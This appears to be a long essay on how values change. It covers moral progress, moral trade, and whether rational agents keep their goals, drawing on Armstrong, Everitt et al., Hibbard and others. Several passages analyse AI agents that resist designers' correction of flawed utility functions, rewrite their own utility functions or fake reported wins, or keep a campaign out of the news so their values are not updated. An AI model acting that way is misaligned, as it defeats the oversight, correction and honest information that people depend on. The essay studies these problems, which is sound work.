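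The researchers then let a different agent explore 50 of the new levels without any rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two and got the coin in 65.4% of levels. In another version, a person looked at one picture of success for each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent then got it in 71.7% of levels. Exploring the new levels could show the agent that the two goals no longer coincided, but not which one the programmers had wanted.

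Averaging two goals helps when an agent can do well on both, for example by getting the coin and then going right. Armstrong told AXRP that human values often combine well because they have diminishing returns. Nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers people might give leave a world with both art and living people. He accepted that this doesn't work for directly opposed values, such as wanting people to flourish and wanting them to suffer.

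The interviewer, Daniel Filan, based an objection on that weakness. Suppose someone has always seemed to want more money in the bank. Her past choices fit equally well with wanting more only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and wanting less after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the ordinary interpretation favors more money and the other favors less, so they cancel out.

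Armstrong replied that her behaviour shows no sign of such a reversal, and that she would reject it if asked. He compared the problem to induction in science, where people ignore theories in which the laws of nature suddenly reverse for no reason. This is a good reason to dismiss the blockchain interpretation, but it doesn't settle the shopper's case, because caring mainly about health and caring mainly about tradition are both ordinary.

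### Growing awareness

Decision theorists study a related problem called growing awareness, in which a person discovers possibilities she had never considered. Ordinary Bayesian learning can rule possibilities out but can't add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who could plan for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a new continent.

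In their model, a state of the world specifies what each available act would lead to. Suppose a merchant can send a ship by either of two routes, and each voyage would either succeed or fail. There are 2² = 4 states, and he gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. He then learns that either voyage might instead find a continent, which makes 3² = 9 states. If he gives the five new states a total of 20%, the old ones fall to 32%, 24%, 16% and 8%. The most probable old state is still four times as probable as the least probable one. In general, for any two old states s and s′,

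π₂(s) / π₂(s′) = π₁(s) / π₁(s′),

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities before and after the discovery. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. When a Bayesian rules out some states, she shares their probability among the remaining ones in proportion, and the merchant does the opposite.

The theory assumes that the merchant's preferences between gambles on the old outcomes stay the same, so if success was worth 1 and failure 0, they can keep those values. It doesn't require him to give the new states a probability of 20%, and it doesn't set the value of a continent, which could be 50 or −50. An economist could work out from the merchant's later choices what value he gave the continent, but not why he chose it.

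The assumption also applies only to outcomes that appear in both the old model and the new one. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the result to discoveries that rule out some of the old states. The shopper's difficulty is different, because "natural jam" no longer names a single outcome whose value she could carry over.

A person may also know in advance that she will discover something she can't yet imagine. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) discusses someone deciding whether to have a child. She groups everything she can't foresee into a "catch-all" event. Suppose she gives this event a probability of 10%. Having a child is worth 10 to her if the event doesn't happen, and remaining childless is worth 8 either way. If she prefers to remain childless, she must value having a child in the catch-all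 event at less than −10, because at −10 the two options would have the same expected value (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8). Karni and Vierø (2016) similarly model people who assign utilities to outcomes they can't imagine and that may not exist.

To explain where such a value might come from, Steele and Stefánsson propose that she defer to a version of herself who is more aware but otherwise the same. Under certain conditions, her present value for an outcome o should be

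v(o) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ) vᵢ(o),

where each vᵢ is a value function she might have once she is more aware, and P(vᵢ) is the probability that she will have it. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that she will value the outcome at −20 and a 30% chance that she will value it at +10, she should value it at −11 now, and remain childless.

The formula holds only if she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change, expects to keep the same probabilities for the events, and does not care which values she ends up with. It may be hard to know whether anything else will change, since parenthood could alter what she cares about as well as what she can imagine. The formula also relies on her later self's values, and that self must still decide what the outcome is worth once she knows what it is like.

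### Learning, choice or drift

The new definition of death looks like a case of learning. If someone in 1900 had heard of a patient whose heart stopped during an operation but who was walking the next day, she would probably have said that the patient hadn't died. Her values already implied that answer, although the old definition gave the wrong one.

The person who chose the coin for the agent also gave it information, because the programmers had always wanted the coin. The shopper may have no such fact to discover. If she thinks about why she bought natural jam and realises that she was worried about her health, she has learned something about her values. But if health, tradition and clean production all mattered to her, and she never had to trade one against another, there may be no correct weights to find, in which case she has to choose them. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests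 that when even people's meta-preferences leave several extensions open, they might adopt a cautious mixture of them and accept that they will never "learn" anything more.

The heater with the broken thermometer is an example of drift. If the search happened to find the reversed map, the agent would begin to prefer a cold room without any evidence or reason for the change.

The heater's utility function covered everything in the agent's old model but had no value for leaking heat, so it was never fully specified. De Blanc suggests that, before turning the agent on, programmers could complete the function by translating it into every model the agent might adopt. But if they used his method, leaking heat would be worth 1 from the start, and the agent could never recognise this as a mistake.

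Armstrong said on AXRP that he wants extrapolation to be something that "could be Bayesian in retrospect", meaning that once it was finished, one could describe the agent as having gathered evidence about a single utility function all along. But the shopper could describe herself this way whether she ended up valuing the yeast jam at 0 or at 1, so the description can't show that her original preference already determined that value.

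## Moral progress in groups whose members keep their values

A society can improve morally even if none of its members changes what they value, because its decisions depend on whose values it counts as well as on what those values are.

Suppose two landowners in a valley force three labourers to work for them. Keeping forced labour rather than abolishing it is worth +3 to each owner and −4 to each labourer. At first the valley's council counts only the owners, gets 2 × 3 = +6, and keeps the practice. Later it counts everyone, gets 2 × 3 − 3 × 4 = −6, and abolishes it. The council has changed only whose utilities it counts, and the owners' and labourers' utility functions have stayed the same.

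Armstrong suggested this route to moral progress, in which everyone's preferences get roughly equal weight. Rough equality is enough in the valley, because if each labourer counts w times as much as an owner, the total is 6 − 12w, which is negative whenever w is more than one half.

Counting everyone does not guarantee a good result. With five owners and three labourers, the total would be 15 − 12 = +3, and the council would keep forced labour. Armstrong mentions human rights as a rule one might add to the sum, which would prevent this. The sum also needs a common scale for different people's satisfaction, which their choices don't provide. An owner could accept that everyone counts equally but insist that owners feel everything three times as strongly as labourers. Each owner's +3 would become +9, and the total would be +6 again.

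The council also needs a reason to change its rule. An owner who already cares about everyone might vote for the change after learning how much the labourers suffer. If the owners care only about themselves, the labourers may have to strike or protest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will reach a very good future, points out that many groups won better treatment by advocating for themselves, which chickens cannot do. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. A society that counts all its human members fairly will still do nothing for chickens unless some of those members care about them or the society counts the chickens too.

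### Compliance, institutions and wealth

People often fall short of standards they already hold. After abolition, every employer in the valley might agree that workers should get their wages on time, yet many might pay late out of carelessness. If these employers become more careful, the workers are better off, though nobody has adopted a new standard. An agent that always maximises expected utility cannot improve this way. It can behave better only if it learns something or its options change.

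Institutions can change those options. If an employer gains 3 by withholding wages, and an inspector catches half of the employers who do this and imposes a fine that costs each of them 8, his expected gain from withholding is 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. He therefore pays the wages, although he cares no more about his workers than before.

Wealth can reduce the sacrifice that decent behaviour requires. Suppose a household's utility from grain is 10 times the natural logarithm of the number of sacks it has, and giving a sack to a hungry stranger is worth 2 to it. If it has 3 sacks, giving one away lowers its utility from grain by about 4.1, so it refuses. If it has 30, the loss is about 0.3, so it gives. The household becomes generous once it has six sacks, although its utility function hasn't changed.

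In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality, which extends moral concern beyond a person's own group, a "luxury good". They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect predators' chemicals in the water. In their view, people tend to develop a narrow morality if they grow up among signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. Safety and prosperity make a wider morality possible, but a society can lose it if harsh conditions return, or if people wrongly believe they have. Similarly, a false rumour of famine could stop the household from giving.

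As evidence, Buchanan and Powell cite experiments by Joseph Henrich and his collaborators. One player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. But this doesn't show that their utility functions were the same as everyone else's. They may have learned that unfair offers fail, or growing up among markets may have taught them to value fairness for its own sake. In the second case, each generation could keep its values for life while the next generation acquired different ones.

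The philosopher Hanno Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that if inclusive attitudes are a luxury, they will be out of reach in the poor and violent places that most need them. He would rely more on institutions that "economize on moral motivation", which can work even when people's sympathies are narrow. The wage inspector is an example. Somebody still has to appoint the inspector, but self-interest might be enough motivation, since honest employers gain when rivals can't undercut them by cheating.

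### Moral trade

People who disagree about morality can also bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Both also approve of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

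Suppose each of them values a dollar for their own side at 1, a dollar for the other side at −1, and a dollar for Oxfam at 0.3. Without the deal, each values the two donations together at 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. With it, each values them at 2,000 × 0.3 = 600. The deal can still be worthwhile if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other, each values the two political donations together at 1,000 − 500 = 500, which is still less than 600. Ord calculates that in this case the deal is worthwhile if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for one's own side.

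People who aren't opponents can also trade. Ord imagines Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty. Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul becomes a vegetarian. Trades like this may be easiest between people who care about different things. Forethought observes that a worshipper of one god has less to gain from bargaining with a worshipper of another than with an environmentalist.

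Governments and charities have made similar deals. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc describes how Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt in 1987 in return for protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed. In two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, Pelc found that large majorities were open to moral trades over party politics and over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing. The main practical worry was whether the other side would be honest.

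Ord divides this worry in two, because Victoria has to trust both that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Legal problems can also hinder trades. Before the 2012 presidential election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades took place, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on its request for legal advice.

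A moral trade makes the world better only by the traders' own standards. It may harm other people, and the prospect of payment may encourage bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Forethought considers a person who threatens to mistreat animals unless someone who cares about them hands over resources.

Bargains can also preserve an unfair starting point. Suppose each labourer in the valley offered to give up something worth 2.5 in exchange for freedom. The owners would receive 7.5 in total, or 3.75 each, more than the 3 they each get from forced labour. Each labourer would lose 2.5 instead of 4. All five would prefer this deal to forced labour, but a council that counted everyone could have freed the labourers without taking anything from them.

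### Contracts that change values

Moral traders usually want to change the other person's moral views as well as their behaviour. Pelc contrasts them with people who trade berries. Someone who likes blueberries is glad that her neighbour prefers raspberries, because it leaves more blueberries for her. But Rebecca would rather Christopher shared her view of guns than bargain with him.

Armstrong imagines a contract in which a person agrees to make their own values more anarchist, and in exchange an anarchist party moves its values towards the person's. This goes further than working for the party and repeating its slogans, which would change only the person's behaviour.

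Rebecca and Christopher's deal shows why someone might want such a contract. Suppose they expect to donate every year and can't check each other's donations. These are the yearly results for Rebecca, by her present values:

| | Christopher gives to Oxfam | Christopher gives to gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca gives to Oxfam | 600 | −700 |
| Rebecca gives to gun rights | 1,300 | 0 |

Whatever Christopher does, Rebecca does better by secretly giving to gun rights, and he has the same reason to cheat her, so both cheat and end up with 0. Ord notes that this problem is especially hard for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Under most forms of consequentialism, they should break a promise if keeping it would have worse consequences.

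Now suppose each could choose to care less about guns, so that a dollar for their own side was worth only 0.2 to them and a dollar for the other side −0.2. Both would then prefer to give to Oxfam, even with nobody watching. By her present values, Rebecca would get 600 a year if they both changed and 0 if neither did, so she should agree to the change.

Rebecca's fixed utility function doesn't prevent this, because it ranks whole outcomes, and her future values are only one part of an outcome. She would normally want to keep her values, since a future Rebecca with different ones would do less for gun rights, but here Christopher's change more than makes up for that loss.

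She needs to be fairly confident that he will really change. If he only pretends to change, she will give to Oxfam while he goes on giving to gun control, and by her present values she will get −700. If q is the probability that he really changes, she should sign only if 600q − 700(1 − q) is positive, so q must be above about 54%. She might also refuse if she values her commitment to gun rights for its own sake.

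After the change, Rebecca no longer has the utility function that led her to sign. Her old values gave her a reason to change, so this is not value drift. Those values might also give her reasons to alter herself that have nothing to do with bargaining.

### Which of these changes are moral progress

Buchanan and Powell distinguish changes that are improvements from a moral point of view from moral progress strictly speaking. If a natural change in the environment wiped out a deadly parasite, the world would be better, but they would not call this moral progress. In its most demanding sense, which they call "robust", moral progress must involve using or improving people's moral capacities, such as the ability to appreciate moral arguments and act from moral motives.

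They also accept a weaker sense that includes improvements people bring about for selfish reasons. In 212, for example, the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free men in Roman territory. Some historians think he did it to quell unrest, raise more taxes or find more soldiers. If these historians are right, the edict was moral progress only in the weaker sense.

Buchanan and Powell list ten types of moral progress:

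1. Better compliance with valid moral norms, as when fewer people kill because more of them think killing is wrong.
2. Better moral concepts, such as the concept of sexual harassment.
3. Better understandings of the virtues, as when honour comes to mean integrity instead of a readiness to fight.
4. Better moral motivation, as when people feel sympathy for anyone who suffers and not only for their families.
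5. Better moral reasoning, such as applying a principle more consistently.
6. Proper demoralisation, in which people rightly stop condemning something, such as lending money at interest.
7. Proper moralisation, in which people rightly start condemning something, such as duelling.
8. Better understandings of moral standing, such as the growing recognition during the campaign against slavery that Africans were equals.
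9. Better understandings of what morality is, such as rejecting the idea that it is only a bargain among those who can help or harm one another.
10. Better understandings of justice, such as recognising that people can owe it to future generations.

The list is provisional. Buchanan and Powell suspect that better concepts and better reasoning are moral progress only if they lead to better conduct, motives or virtues.

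Most of these changes could happen while everyone's terminal values stayed the same, as long as the improved view followed from those values. Better motivation is the hardest to reconcile with fixed values. A man who cared only about his family and comes to care about strangers for their own sake has a new utility function. But Buchanan and Powell also say that motivation improves when moral motives influence people's actions more. By that standard, the household with 30 sacks has made progress, even though only its harvest has changed.

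The decision to count everyone is robust progress if moral arguments did much to persuade the council. If the council agreed only because it feared a revolt, its motives were like Caracalla's, although the labourers may have used their own moral capacities in demanding justice. An employer who pays wages only to avoid a fine conforms to a norm but does not comply with it in Buchanan and Powell's sense.

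Conformity can turn into compliance over time. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen roughly fiftyfold since about 1450. Buchanan and Powell discuss the theory that stronger states and growing markets caused the early decline by making peaceful behaviour advantageous. If so, the decline was not robust progress at first, but they think many people have since come to accept a norm against killing that also protects strangers. Ord similarly suggests, following Aristotle, that a person who gives up meat as part of a trade may become more compassionate through habit. The person's values might then change after all.

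Moral trade usually involves moral motives on at least one side, but Buchanan and Powell also require the result to be better by valid moral norms. The traders' agreement can't guarantee that. Rebecca's contract sends more money to Oxfam, but neither she nor Christopher has learned anything about guns. If one of them was right about guns, that person now cares less about something that matters. Whether their new values are better depends on what makes a change of values an improvement.

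The value of moral progress may lie in the result, in the change itself, or in both. In *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016) uses the example of Geert, a racist who renounces his views after someone secretly alters his brain. If people make moral progress only through their own efforts, Geert has made none. Rønnow-Rasmussen is still inclined to say that the world has made progress, partly because the change corrects an error. He adds that if the world can make progress without doing anything, it is hard to see why Geert can't do so in the same sense.

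Rønnow-Rasmussen also argues that a country can make moral progress even if no person in it does. Sweden forcibly sterilised an estimated 21,000 people under its eugenics law between 1934 and 1976. He believes the law's repeal in 1976 was partly due to people's own moral progress, but he thinks Sweden would have made progress even if the repeal had happened entirely for other reasons.

If progress is valuable only for its result, it doesn't matter why the valley's council abolished forced labour. If some of its value lies in correcting a wrong, the labourers' offer to buy their freedom looks worse than abolition, both because it would leave them poorer and because it would treat the owners as if they had been entitled to the labour.

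## When an agent would let its own values change

Rebecca was willing to care less about guns because Christopher would do the same in return. She would refuse a pill that made her value gun control exactly as much as she now values gun rights if she got nothing in exchange. She expects to donate $1,000 a year for the next ten years. By her present values, those donations are worth +10,000 if she refuses the pill and −10,000 if she takes it, because she would then give the money to the other side. She would refuse even if she were sure that she would be glad afterwards, because her utility function ranks what her money does, not how she will feel about it.

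Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that similar reasoning would lead almost all self-improving AI systems to protect their utility functions, although he allows for some exceptions. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". It can arise even if the agent has no attachment to its values as such, as long as it uses them to compare possible futures, including ones in which it has different values.

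### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses what to do in the world and which utility function to use from then on. Each step gives it a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. They compare three kinds of agent:

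- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, however it modifies itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that a new function would change how it acts.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a computer and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. By its original function, the agent averages 0.6 a step if it plays well. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to play well and would average 0.1 by that same function.

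| Agent | Score for keeping its utility function | Score for rewriting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, and may afterwards care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its function and changing it, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its function. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's later actions will still be the best ones by its original utility function, whatever modifications it makes. It might rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but not to pursue different goals.

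The theorem doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report false wins, because that would change its observations, not its values. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent's values are good. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, objects that no agent has a perfect model of the world. An agent that never chose an action it believed would change its utility function could still change it by mistake. Dennis was replying to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who holds that a fully autonomous agent could revise its goals in the light of its values. She describes a machine that makes paper clips to serve humanity and turns to something else when people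 have enough of them. The machine's terminal goal of serving humanity would stay the same, even though its behavior looked flexible, because making paper clips was only an instrumental goal.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

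Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she stops painting. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she was not irrational on either day.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that the agent was irrational to decide against pressing the button, because she still wanted a blue wall at that moment and knew that she would not get one unless she kept wanting it. The paper's answer is that while someone still has a goal, she cannot fail to achieve it because she has abandoned it. But the critic's complaint is that the agent failed to take a necessary step towards her goal on the first day, when she still had it.

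This dispute is partly about what a goal is. Southan defined a goal in the discussion as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and perhaps a person need not act on an intention she has dropped. But if Marian's utility function ranks a future with a blue wall above one with a half-painted wall, she does better by pressing the button, whatever she will want tomorrow.

### Whether human minds work this way

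*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, questions whether capable minds need a fixed terminal goal. It describes the usual picture as a "wrapper", a single goal that directs all the agent's abilities and that nothing the agent learns or does can alter. Humans became far more capable than other apes, apparently without one. Their goals often change, and they often welcome this. The essay accepts that an agent with a wrapper would try to keep it, but points out that this does not explain why an agent would have one in the first place.

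People's attitudes to their future values seem mixed. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference*, an essay by Armstrong, observed that many people expect their values at 80 to be quite different from those they had at 18, and aren't bothered by this. Another replied that some of this change may be instrumental. For example, a man may expect to become more conservative because he will have savings and a family. People also sometimes guard their values, as when a recovering gambler avoids old friends who might make betting seem harmless again.

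Someone could also defend the wrapper by saying that a person has a fixed rule for how her values change, as in Yudkowsky's account of Mary. But if we count every change she later approves of as following her rule, the claim that she has one doesn't let us predict anything.

More modestly, an agent can use its old values to choose new ones and set their limits. A person with ordinary scruples about stealing and kindness may find that they don't help her choose between charities. She adopts a utilitarian principle to make that choice. Because the principle would also permit some thefts, which she still thinks are wrong, she applies it only to charitable giving. Her values have changed, but an agent with a fully specified utility function would never need such a change, because its function would already rank the charities.

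### When others react to the agent's values

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that the world responds to what the agent does, not to its utility function. This assumption often fails when other people are involved, as with a contract like Rebecca's or a threat.

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do an agent 50 units of harm unless it gives up 10. The blackmailer makes the threat because it knows the agent would rather lose 10 than 50 and will pay. If the agent visibly changed its utility function so that giving in was worth −1,000, a blackmailer who understood the change would have nothing to gain from a threat and might not make one. The agent would then lose nothing, by its original values, instead of 10. But someone might carry out a threat anyway, and the agent would lose 50, so the change is worth making only if the chance of that is below 20%.

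The agent still judges the change by its current values, as the basic argument requires, but it no longer assumes that keeping those values is the best way to serve them.

### What growth costs

An agent may also value change for its own sake. If its utility function ranks a life with moral growth above one without it, the agent has a reason to let its values change. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the agent cares about modifications to itself only for their consequences. But an agent that values growth still has to weigh it against what its changed values will make it do.

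Consider an agent that splits 100 units of resources between two goods. If it gets a units of one and b units of the other, it values the result at

0.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b.

The agent does best by taking 50 units of each, which is worth about 3.91. If its weights drift to 0.6 and 0.4, it will take 60 and 40, which is worth 3.89 by its original standard. That loss of about 0.02 is as bad as losing 2 of the 100 units. If its weights drift to 0.9 and 0.1, it will take 90 and 10, which is worth 3.40 by the original standard. That loss of about 0.51 is as bad as losing 40 of the units.

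If one weight moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + d and the other to 0.5 − d, the exact loss is

−½ ln(1 − 4d²),

which is close to 2d² when d is small. The larger drift is four times the size of the smaller one but costs 25 times as much. Small changes are cheap because the agent starts from its best split, and near the best split it hardly matters if a few units go to the wrong good. An agent that values growth for its own sake can therefore afford small changes more easily than large ones. If growth is worth 0.05 to it, it can let its weights move to about 0.65 and 0.35 before the loss outweighs the benefit.

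### Armstrong's three proposals

In his research agenda, Armstrong suggested three ways to keep moral change going after a person's values have settled. One was a planned slide towards less selfish values, which he thought felt like a cheat. Suppose a man gives a weight of 0.9 to his own share of the 100 units and 0.1 to other people's, and arranges for the weights to move by 0.01 a year until they are equal in 40 years. If his utility function includes this timetable, with different weights for different dates, his values never change. If it doesn't, he will see the equal split as a loss of about 0.37 by his present standard and will want to cancel the slide.

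If he already thinks equal weights are better, he has little reason to wait 40 years, unless a sudden change would be hard on him or his family. Either way, the gradual shift in his weights is not moral learning, because nothing he discovers in those 40 years can speed it up, stop it or change where it ends.

Armstrong also considered letting values change freely within set limits. If the agent with two goods keeps each weight between 0.4 and 0.6, it never loses more than about 0.02 at a time. The limits contain the damage but don't produce learning, since an agent that changed its weights by coin toss every year would also stay inside them. Armstrong recognised that someone would have to define the permitted areas carefully to prevent random change. Whoever sets the limits must also know in advance where the mistakes are. A slaveholder in 1750, for example, might have let his views on diet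 and worship change, but not his belief that he had a right to own people.

The remaining proposal treats continued moral learning as a process that people enjoy and will give up some efficiency to keep. Armstrong recognized that the agent would have to be rewarded for actual changes, because an agent that valued only the possibility of change would preserve that possibility and never change.

Rewarding an agent for actual changes to its values doesn't by itself produce moral learning. If any change at all earns the agent 0.05, it will move its weights to 0.501 and 0.499 and stop there. If it earns 0.04 for every 0.1 that a weight moves, it will move by about 0.1 in either direction, because the reward and the loss are the same both ways. To produce moral learning, the reward has to depend on why the values changed, for instance on whether a sound argument changed them. This seems to be the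 most promising of the three proposals, but it requires a fixed account of good moral learning in the agent's utility function, including a standard for sound arguments if the reward depends on them.

### An agent that doesn't mind changing

Armstrong has also designed an agent that neither seeks nor resists a change in its values. His essay on indifference begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else offers to give the malaria charity £9 a day, the donor should be equally happy to send his own £10 to Oxfam, because he values that as much as another £1 for the malaria charity. Armstrong thinks an agent can be compensated for a change of values in the same way. Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer only in return for something that, by his present values, makes up for everything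 he would do as a murderer.

People may be unable to pay that price, but a designer can pay an artificial agent in utility. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong describes an agent that maximises u until it receives a signal to maximise v instead. Its overall score U then changes from u to

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u).

Here E(v | u→v) is how much v the agent expects to achieve if it changes, and E(u | u→u) is how much u it would have expected to achieve if it had not changed. To make sense of the second case, Armstrong sends the signal through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it forever.

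For example, suppose an agent that makes tea expects to achieve 12 units of utility if it keeps its values, and 30 units if it switches to valuing coffee. If it switches, its score becomes its coffee utility minus 30 plus 12, which it expects to equal 12, so it gains nothing by hurrying or blocking the signal to switch. It also wouldn't gain by persuading its programmers to give it an easier goal worth 100, because the formula would then subtract 100 instead of 30. The same adjustment removes one motive for steering a learning process.

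Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure maximiser of u before the switch and of v after it. Before the switch, it therefore plans as if the signal to switch will never get through. If the tea-maker can gain either 5 units now or 8 next week, it will wait for the 8, even if it knows that by next week it will care only about coffee and won't collect them. Armstrong also admits that the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now, and that it may fail to maintain the equipment that updates its values.

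One commenter objected that the agent would be just as willing to let a saboteur change its values, and that it passively accepts values from others instead of trying to learn them. Armstrong answered that only certain approved processes, such as particular conversations with particular people, would trigger the compensation, and that the agent would resist other changes. This answers the first objection if the designers can describe the approved processes exactly, but it leaves the second unanswered. Armstrong prefers a passive agent because he thinks an AI with a strong desire to improve its values might do so in dangerous ways, and he would rather add any such desire as a separate part that people can adjust. Until they add it, all the moral learning has to come from whoever signals the agent to change its values.

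### Hibbard's periodic updates

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a powerful AI system that learns people's values statistically and acts on an average of them, adjusted to help the least satisfied people more. The system evaluates the future by people's current values. If it used their future values, it could score well by making people easier to please, as in Yudkowsky's example of a machine that makes its programmer want iron.

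People's values will keep changing, and Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve values people used to hold. He asks whether anyone today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. His system therefore relearns people's values at regular intervals, perhaps at every step, and replaces its utility function with a new one.

Hibbard had proved an earlier version of the result that a maximiser will not choose to modify itself. He argues that the result doesn't apply here, because it covers only changes the agent chooses. In his design the update is part of the program and happens whether or not it scores well under the present utility function.

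Suppose a system's values are updated to match what people approve of. Most people now approve of fish farming, but the system predicts that a new campaign will turn them against it. After the next update, the system would close the farms. Its current values count that as a loss, so it has a reason to keep the campaign out of the news. Everitt and colleagues identify the same danger in value learners whose utility function changes as they learn, and expect a realistic one to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Dewey's value learner avoids this because its single fixed utility function already accounts for what it might learn. Hibbard notes that an agent's utility function can conflict with its own definition, and develops an agent that models itself to avoid such conflicts. Armstrong's compensation might also help, since it would make the system indifferent to what people come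 to value.

The system also needs a rule for whose values to learn. Hibbard suggests that the people whose values it already learns could decide by consensus whom to add. Under that rule, a council that began with only the two landowners would have counted the labourers only if both owners agreed.

### Choosing values one does not yet have

Humans often have to decide whether to become someone with different values, and three philosophers have asked how they could make that decision rationally. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about most. Becoming a parent is a real example, and becoming a vampire is an imaginary one. Someone who has never been a vampire doesn't know what it is like. Her vampire friends all say they love it, but they are judging it by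 tastes she doesn't have.

Paul concludes that such a person can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and giving it a value. She could rely on statistics about how satisfied other people are, but Paul thinks she would then set aside her own point of view on a decision about her own life. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

A fully specified utility function assigns a value even to outcomes the agent can't imagine. The agent may not know that value, but it can estimate it, as in Steele and Stefánsson's account of growing awareness. It can't, however, regard the vampire's tastes as a rival standard. A person, by contrast, would still have to decide whether to judge being a vampire by her present tastes or her later ones, even if she knew exactly what it was like.

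Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that a person should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the agent with two goods must divide next year's 100 units now, and knows that its weights, currently 0.5 each, will by then be 0.9 and 0.1. If it counts its present and future selves equally, the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so it sets aside 70 units of one good and 30 of the other. Its utility is then about 0.09 below the maximum by its present weights and 0.12 below the maximum by its later ones, so neither self does very badly.

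The method needs a common scale for the different selves, which raises the same difficulty as comparing moral theories. It also needs weights for them, and Pettigrew does not claim that one set is correct for everybody. An agent that counts only its present self is Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, and one that counts only its future self is their hedonistic agent. In the chess player's case, keeping its utility function is worth 6 to both selves, while rewriting it is worth 1 to the present self and 10 to the future one. The rewrite has the higher weighted average once the future self gets more than about 56% of the weight. Anyone who uses Pettigrew's method therefore needs a further reason to discount a future self who is satisfied with everything.

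In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard looks at people who try to acquire a value over time, such as a student who takes a class in classical music because she hopes to learn to love it. If the student wanted only a good grade, her present values would fully explain what she does, and she would not be trying to acquire a new one. If nothing in her present values supported taking the class, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Callard argues that the student acts on a reason she herself sees as incomplete, which Callard calls a proleptic reason. The student already faintly senses that the music is worth loving, but she expects to understand why only when she has learned to hear it properly, and she measures herself against the person she is trying to become.

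An agent that knows the value of every outcome can't aspire in this sense, because it has no reason to think that its present valuation of music is defective. A value learner comes closer, because it can give some probability to the view that music is worth far more than it now estimates, and take the class to find out. But that view must be among the hypotheses it starts with, whereas Callard's student may be unable to say what she hopes to find.

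Callard explains how a person could take part in changing her own values without already having the new ones. Her account is less helpful to someone deciding which values to aspire to, because a cult recruit may also feel that his present understanding is poor and trust that he will see the point of the teachings later.

### Development without drift, and fixing values too early

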